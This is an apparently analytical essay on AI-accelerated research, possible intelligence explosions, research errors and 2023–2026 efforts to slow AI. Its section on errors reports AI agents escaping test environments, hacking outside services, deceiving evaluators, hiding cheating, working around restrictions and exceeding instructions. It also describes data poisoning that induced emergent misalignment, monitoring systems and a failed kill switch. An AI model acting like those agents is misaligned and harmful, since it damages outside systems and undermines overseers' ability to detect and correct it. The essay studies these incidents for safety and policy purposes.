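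Efficient algorithms increase the number of people who could take a given step. If the sixfold rate held, matching a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 in about two and a half years, which a thousand H100s could perform in a month. The wait would be longer if the new methods worked less well at small scale. The largest companies would be further ahead by then, so a small group could repeat an old step more easily than it could take a new one first. But the unilateralist's curse applies even to an old step if others had known how to take it and had chosen not to.

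### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Progress can run at twice its old speed for years without speeding up any further. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, which in the growth model means that r is above 1. Davidson (2026) treats faster progress and an explosion as separate questions in *Updates from METR report*. Because of METR's findings, he now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion only moderately, and he thinks it "could go either way".

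Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The evidence has improved most for the first link, since a moderate gain on the index brought a large increase in the research that AI could do. On the second link, he notes that progress has sped up even though the supply of chips has not grown any faster. That counts against the strictest view in the bottleneck debate, that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A shortage of experiments could still slow progress later. Even if the loop never sustains itself, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

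How much a shortage of experiments matters depends on how well AI chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant, human or AI, designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models at the end of 2025 would have been only about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

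Getting 2.3 times as much out of each experiment is a bit like owning 2.3 times as many chips, so this is the most direct evidence against the bottleneck so far. But it comes from only eight tasks, all small enough to test, and the largest training runs may need a different kind of judgment. AI also did worse at a related skill, choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often a model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers who had compared pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. AI seems to be better at getting answers from experiments than at judging which projects are worthwhile, though taste in safety research may also be harder to define.

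METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". So in the data so far, people are still part of every round of improvement.

### Anthropic's threshold and Altman's singularity

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In a May 2026 review, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but criticized the company's earlier reasoning for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

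In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models might already have crossed the twofold threshold.

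On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement shows that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously, but it adds little evidence about the acceleration itself, because it is a forecast by a company whose investors might be pleased to hear it.

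Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone much further on a podcast on July 25, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who run an executive education program at the University of Sydney, disagreed within a week. In the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's internal settings are fixed while people use it, and producing a better model requires another training run, with thousands of chips and data that people have prepared. People start each run, although AI helps with parts of the work.

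People do start the rounds, and METR's findings in November still support this. But the fixed settings matter little to Good's argument, which requires a machine that can design a better successor, not one that changes itself while it runs. Any suggestion that AI plays only a minor part in the work is also out of date. If METR's guess is even roughly right, AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at one of the leading companies.

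Riemer and Peter also object that AI has no goals of its own, and that there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could overtake people. Both points may be true, but neither rules out an intelligence explosion. Companies supply the goal when they ask AI to improve AI, and an AI that fails at things any child can do might still be an excellent AI researcher. *TasteVal* compared people and machines only on AI research, so it didn't need a general ranking of intelligence.

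Still, Altman's claim goes well beyond the evidence. A doubled rate of improvement on well-specified tasks has not made earlier models of human affairs useless. He may have meant that the transition has begun, but nobody can check this yet, because progress that keeps accelerating and progress that soon stalls can look almost the same at first.

These measurements are even less informative about a single event that starts a runaway. OpenAI's record has 13 models in about four years, so a runaway that took a weekend would fall between two data points. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it assumed that the trend would hold for six months, but could not rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough would break it. Fourteen years have passed since AlexNet without a runaway. If researchers had a 20 percent chance of triggering one each year, the chance of seeing none in that time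 would be only 4 percent. With a 5 percent chance per year, it would be 49 percent. The yearly chance may be higher now, since far more people are working on AI and AI is helping them.

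## Errors in research: what single mistakes have done

Single mistakes in AI and nuclear physics have had effects far out of proportion to their size, though none has started an intelligence explosion. These mistakes are the closest real evidence about Vinge's scenario, in which a researcher changes one small thing and gets a result nobody expected.

### Errors in training and instructions

In 2019 a bug at OpenAI trained a language model overnight to write the worst text it could. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were teaching GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a particular style. People compared samples of its writing, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict which sample they would prefer. GPT-2 then practiced getting high scores from the reward model. A model trained only for a high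 score tends to drift into gibberish, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary English:

score = reward − β × drift

The constant β sets the size of the penalty. While reorganizing the code, somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the score. That alone would have given −reward + β × drift, which favors gibberish, so the failure would have been obvious. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked as intended. Training therefore pushed GPT-2 toward fluent English that people would like as little as possible. Human raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

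The researchers were asleep and discovered the mistake only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) puts the typical delay between a sample and its rating at about 30 minutes, so raters had probably been reading the output for hours, but none of them could stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line. The damage was limited to one small experimental model, which they could retrain.

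A few thousand bad examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked about other subjects, using eight questions they had selected, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. In a later version, which *Nature* published in January 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers about 50 percent of the time.

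When the requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code left the model's general behavior normal, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The effect apparently depended on whether the examples looked like an assistant deceiving someone. The change was also easy to reverse once noticed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored the model's normal behavior by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

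Betley and colleagues used flawed data on purpose, but a company could do so by accident. The consequences would be worse if the bad data reached a reward model, because companies use reward models to train other models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject reversed a leading reward model's preferences in seven other subjects. The effect was less complete in the language model from which the reward model was built. Such an error could have much the same effect as the reversed sign of 2019, but there would be no bug in the code to find.

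Changing a chatbot's behavior doesn't require training. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Among other things, the company told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok soon praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized, said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours, and removed them. Two months earlier, the company had blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions for a burst of unprompted replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Both errors reached the public immediately because Grok was already answering people on X, but xAI only had to edit the instructions to correct them.

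### AI systems that left their test environments

By 2026 AI agents could break into other people's computers, so an error in a laboratory could do harm outside it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. According to the Chinese news report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), the agents had also set up communication between environments that were supposed to be separate, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instruction.

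OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

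Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a large overhead for a developer in a race, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that competitors will skimp on this kind of precaution.

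The stronger controls did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a research agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its network controls had a gap. But the monitoring worked. 吴 reports that the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, that people began to investigate three minutes later, and that they ended the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI rated the incident as less serious than the earlier one.

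OpenAI took two and a half hours to turn off a model that had escaped containment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) noted that the extension came hours after the company disclosed separate incidents from the summer. In one, agents had collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

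The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that events in July showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

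On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

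When Anthropic edited one transcript so that the target looked more obviously real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway. This suggests that the false description of the test was not the only cause. The company called the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to conceal evidence.

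In August, Meta similarly disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organization's system after an independent testing company set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Two companies had the same kind of accident within weeks, which suggests that such accidents do not require an extraordinary mistake.

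The 481 million sessions Anthropic searched also show why rare errors matter. If a dangerous mistake had a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in each session, we would expect about five of them. A trigger could therefore be very unlikely in any single experiment and still be likely across a whole company, provided that most experiments could cause it, but nearly all of those sessions probably could not.

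On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

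Errors are easier to correct when few people can use a model and someone is monitoring it. In July, OpenAI described unwanted behavior by an internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The company's tests had missed the behavior because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Staff noticed it during limited, monitored use. They paused access, wrote new tests, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

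### Two calculations at Los Alamos

Before anyone had built an AI system, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might start a runaway reaction and set the atmosphere on fire. They feared that the explosion would heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and that the heat from this fusion might spread the reaction around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

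A reaction of this kind can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes without heating much because air is so transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so where they were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nuclei react at nearly every close encounter and that each reaction releases the largest plausible amount of energy.

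Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature. In a larger fireball, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would widen the margin again. The physicists still wanted more research, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need to yield 20 million megatons.

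The best example of theory ruling out a runaway is the proof that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, although it was written a year after the first bomb test in July 1945. Physicists had made similar arguments during the war, but Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. James Conant, who watched the test, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

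Eight years after the 1946 report, designers from the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. Their Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings as roughly 5 to 6, so the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as expected.

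The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium and deuterium, both forms of hydrogen, then fuse and release a great deal of energy. The designers expected little from the rest of the lithium, mostly lithium-7. But as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains, neutrons in the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium as well, so the bomb had far more usable fuel than they had thought.

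Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody could stop the explosion once it had begun, and it ended because the bomb blew itself apart, which stopped the reactions. People could only limit the exposure afterwards, and the inhabitants of Rongelap, one of the worst-hit atolls, waited about two days for evacuation. Public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

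Of these cases, Castle Bravo most resembles the scenario Vinge later described, in which a deliberate experiment succeeds far beyond its designers' expectations. But Castle Bravo's designers were already trying to build one of the most powerful bombs in history, and their mistake multiplied its yield by only two and a half.

The calculation about the atmosphere was safer than the one for Castle Bravo because the physicists who made it exaggerated every danger they were unsure of. The bomb's designers made a best estimate, which was wrong because they had left out a reaction. A pessimistic calculation leaves room for some of the reactions people forget to include.

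Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that anyone who calculates a tiny risk should also allow for a flaw in the calculation. Suppose physicists put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, the real risk is about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake in the argument.

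Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ruled out a chain reaction in the atmosphere even under their most pessimistic assumptions. Nobody can yet do the same for a runaway in AI research, because published ranges for the returns to research extend well above 1. AI companies also lack anything as reliable as the physics of colliding nuclei. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But the company describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a goal, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

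### Whether people could stop a worse error

None of the errors at AI companies led to runaway self-improvement. The reversed sign, the flawed code and Grok's instructions changed what a model tended to write but didn't make it better at AI research. The agents that escaped gained access to other people's computers, but no company has reported that the agents used that access to train a more capable successor.

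People also reacted fast enough for some dangers but not others. In the software runaway that Davidson considers, one doubling takes about three weeks on average. If OpenAI had needed the same two and a half hours to shut down such a runaway, the delay would hardly have mattered, because it is about half a percent of that doubling time. It would have mattered a great deal if the agent had been copying itself from machine to machine. The Slammer worm that Vinge mentioned reached most of the computers it could infect in about ten minutes. Stopping output within 35 seconds would help in both cases, but only if somebody has noticed the problem and the system hasn't already copied itself elsewhere.

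A record of successful recoveries is weaker evidence than it looks, even if future systems resemble past ones. If people had stopped all of twenty comparable incidents, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent per incident at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The cases here also include only incidents that somebody noticed. Nobody noticed the false police tip for two months, and a more capable system might hide its actions better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

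A stronger objection is that even many recoveries from errors in weaker systems are little evidence that people could recover from an error in a system that can resist correction. GPT-2 could not have stopped anyone from turning it off, and neither could Grok. A system that knew people would correct it, and had reason to avoid that, might behave well until it had a copy of itself somewhere else.

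The incidents of 2026 give this objection some support. OpenAI's agents deceived evaluators and tried to hide their actions, and another agent escaped about a month after the company announced stronger controls. But Anthropic's models did not hide anything, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape within minutes. This suggests that today's companies can usually stop today's models, though Castle Bravo shows that experts can still miss a single crucial reaction.

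The record suggests that a single mistake can change an AI system's aims much more easily than its abilities. One bug reversed GPT-2's objective overnight, and a thousand examples reversed a reward model's preferences, while large gains in ability have taken companies months of training and enormous numbers of chips. A small error might therefore matter most during an intelligence explosion that people had started deliberately. If AI systems were training their own successors, a corrupted reward model could pass its preferences on to all of them, the kind of inheritance that worried Chalmers.

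## Attempts to slow AI from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and finally the heads of AI companies have tried to slow AI. Their attempts are the most direct test so far of the claim that nobody can. If competition leaves the companies no choice, none of them would slow down without a shock such as a model escaping, and no government could make them. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 only after one of them had escaped.

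### The open letters

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They wanted to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. According to the letter's text on Longterm Wiki, they wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable.

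No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched a new AI company, xAI, within four months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Musk has since indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but the letter's signatories wanted to use the pause for other work, including audits. American AI companies have now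 promised to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, three years and nine months after the letter proposed audits.

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement had no visible effect on the companies, but Scher and colleagues cited it a month later when they published a draft treaty.

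The next appeals came from inside the industry. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Scientific American reported that skeptics suspected a business strategy because Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares days earlier.

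More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reasoning, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* on the blog thezvi, was that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Vinge made the same argument in 1993 and concluded that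 nobody could stop, whereas the employees concluded that governments should make it possible for everyone to slow down together.

The statement influenced the debate more than the development of AI. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate their pace, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later, Amodei used the employees' phrase as the title of an essay.

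### Amodei's proposals

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and he feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take control of computers across the entire internet.

His September plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

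Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Musk's post, "Dario is right", and similar messages from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In June, Scientific American had quoted a prediction that Musk "would never slow down". That prediction could still be right, because praising an essay doesn't require him to slow down.

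David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture, using regulation to protect established companies from competitors. From a very different position, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also warned against trusting Anthropic. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. But he doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its CEO, asked everyone to slow down.

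On November 30 came a second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training.
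- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before it used a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Also that day, Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

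Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and tests, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Limiting the law to frontier models answers most of this objection. But it doesn't help a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier, and safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. If Congress extended the law to those models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

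Anthropic partly accepted his dare. It postponed the main phase of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the release of new frontier models to the general public. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to make later ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. These steps are a small counterexample to the idea that a company in a race can never slow down first.

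The six-week training delay had some benefits for Anthropic, which used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its shares also rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks does matter in the race between those companies, but it makes almost no difference to whether superintelligence is developed this decade.

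The 14-day wait is also short. Suppose each generation of AI takes two months to train, and work on the next one cannot begin without using the new model. Without a wait, there would be six generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about five, a 60-day wait to three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

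Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that slowing by more than the American lead over China would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei, one of the most prominent advocates of slowing AI, therefore accepts a version of the inevitability claim. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That might be the right decision for Anthropic, but his own argument implies that other developers would continue.

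### Washington and Beijing

The American government acted before the executives asked it to. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month called only for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

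The government can therefore take a leading company's best models off the market without a new law. It has been much less willing to use that power to slow development. When the executives called for regulation in September, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, largely deferred to the White House, while Democrats pressed for a stronger response. Senator Mark Warner said Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment".

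Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews are due in January. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no penalties for missing a date.

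None of these commitments limits how fast the companies may improve their models. The auditors could still be useful if the companies later agreed on such a limit, because each company would trust it more if outsiders could check whether its rivals were complying.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders want an AI bill. But Trump could veto one, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

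Berkowitz's claim in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" is less true now. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, said it contained the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

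An essay does not commit China to a policy, and China's standards may do nothing to slow its developers. But Vinge's argument assumes that rivals will go ahead whatever the danger, so it matters if the Chinese leadership is starting to worry about it too. The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote.

### Delayed releases and halted development

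Most of the delays in 2026 kept models from the public without stopping the companies from developing them.

| Measure | What it held back | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic | Public access to two models | 19 days | Development of new models |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | General access | A first phase | Development of new models |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on other models |
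| Anthropic's training delay | The main training phase of one model | At least six weeks | Other research |
| Anthropic's release pause | General access to new frontier models | No end date | Internal use and research |

Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse but does little to slow an intelligence explosion, which would come from the company's own researchers using the model to build the next one. The delay might even speed up their work by freeing chips that would have served customers. But a company with nothing new to sell earns less money to spend on chips, so a long delay could slow its research.

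Withholding models also makes AI progress harder for outsiders to follow. VandeHei and Allen mention an earlier report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If so, the models people can buy are falling further behind the ones the companies have.

### Chips as a lever

Governments could enforce a halt to AI development by controlling the supply of chips. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) A small number of factories make nearly all of these chips, and only a few suppliers provide the memory and the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large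 data centers, which are hard to hide.

China is at a large disadvantage in the size of its data centers. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took one month in Tennessee would take about 14 months in Horinger. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance sixfold a year, they would take about a year and a half to make up a gap of that size. China could narrow the gap by spreading a training run over several sites.

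Smuggling and Chinese chipmaking are weakening American control over AI chips. Smugglers take chips to places where nobody keeps track of them. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but the Chinese company DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. This shows that a Chinese chip industry is growing outside American control, though not that Huawei can replace Nvidia, because running a finished model is easier than training one.

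Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer catch up without repeating all the work. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, and Willison quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown. But distillation also weakens the common argument that Chinese companies would overtake American ones if the Americans slowed down. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, a slowdown would leave them less to copy, and they might catch up without being able to overtake. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors, so an American pause would slow Chinese companies somewhat but not stop them.

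Better algorithms are the hardest problem, because nobody can confine them to a monitored building. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 in about four years at the low end of that range, or in just over one year at the high end.

### Limits on compute

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that no one be allowed to use more than 10^27 operations to train an AI system or more than 10^20 operations per second to run one. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100s working at full speed would reach the limit for running a system, and would reach the training limit in about four months.

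Aguirre's training cap would not have stopped most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, which Kaplan reports took less than 10^26 operations to train. The cap is meant for much stronger systems. Davidson and Houlden supposed that the first AI able to do all AI research would need 10^28 operations with current methods. If that number fell sixfold each year, such an AI could be trained under the cap in about 15 months. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research.

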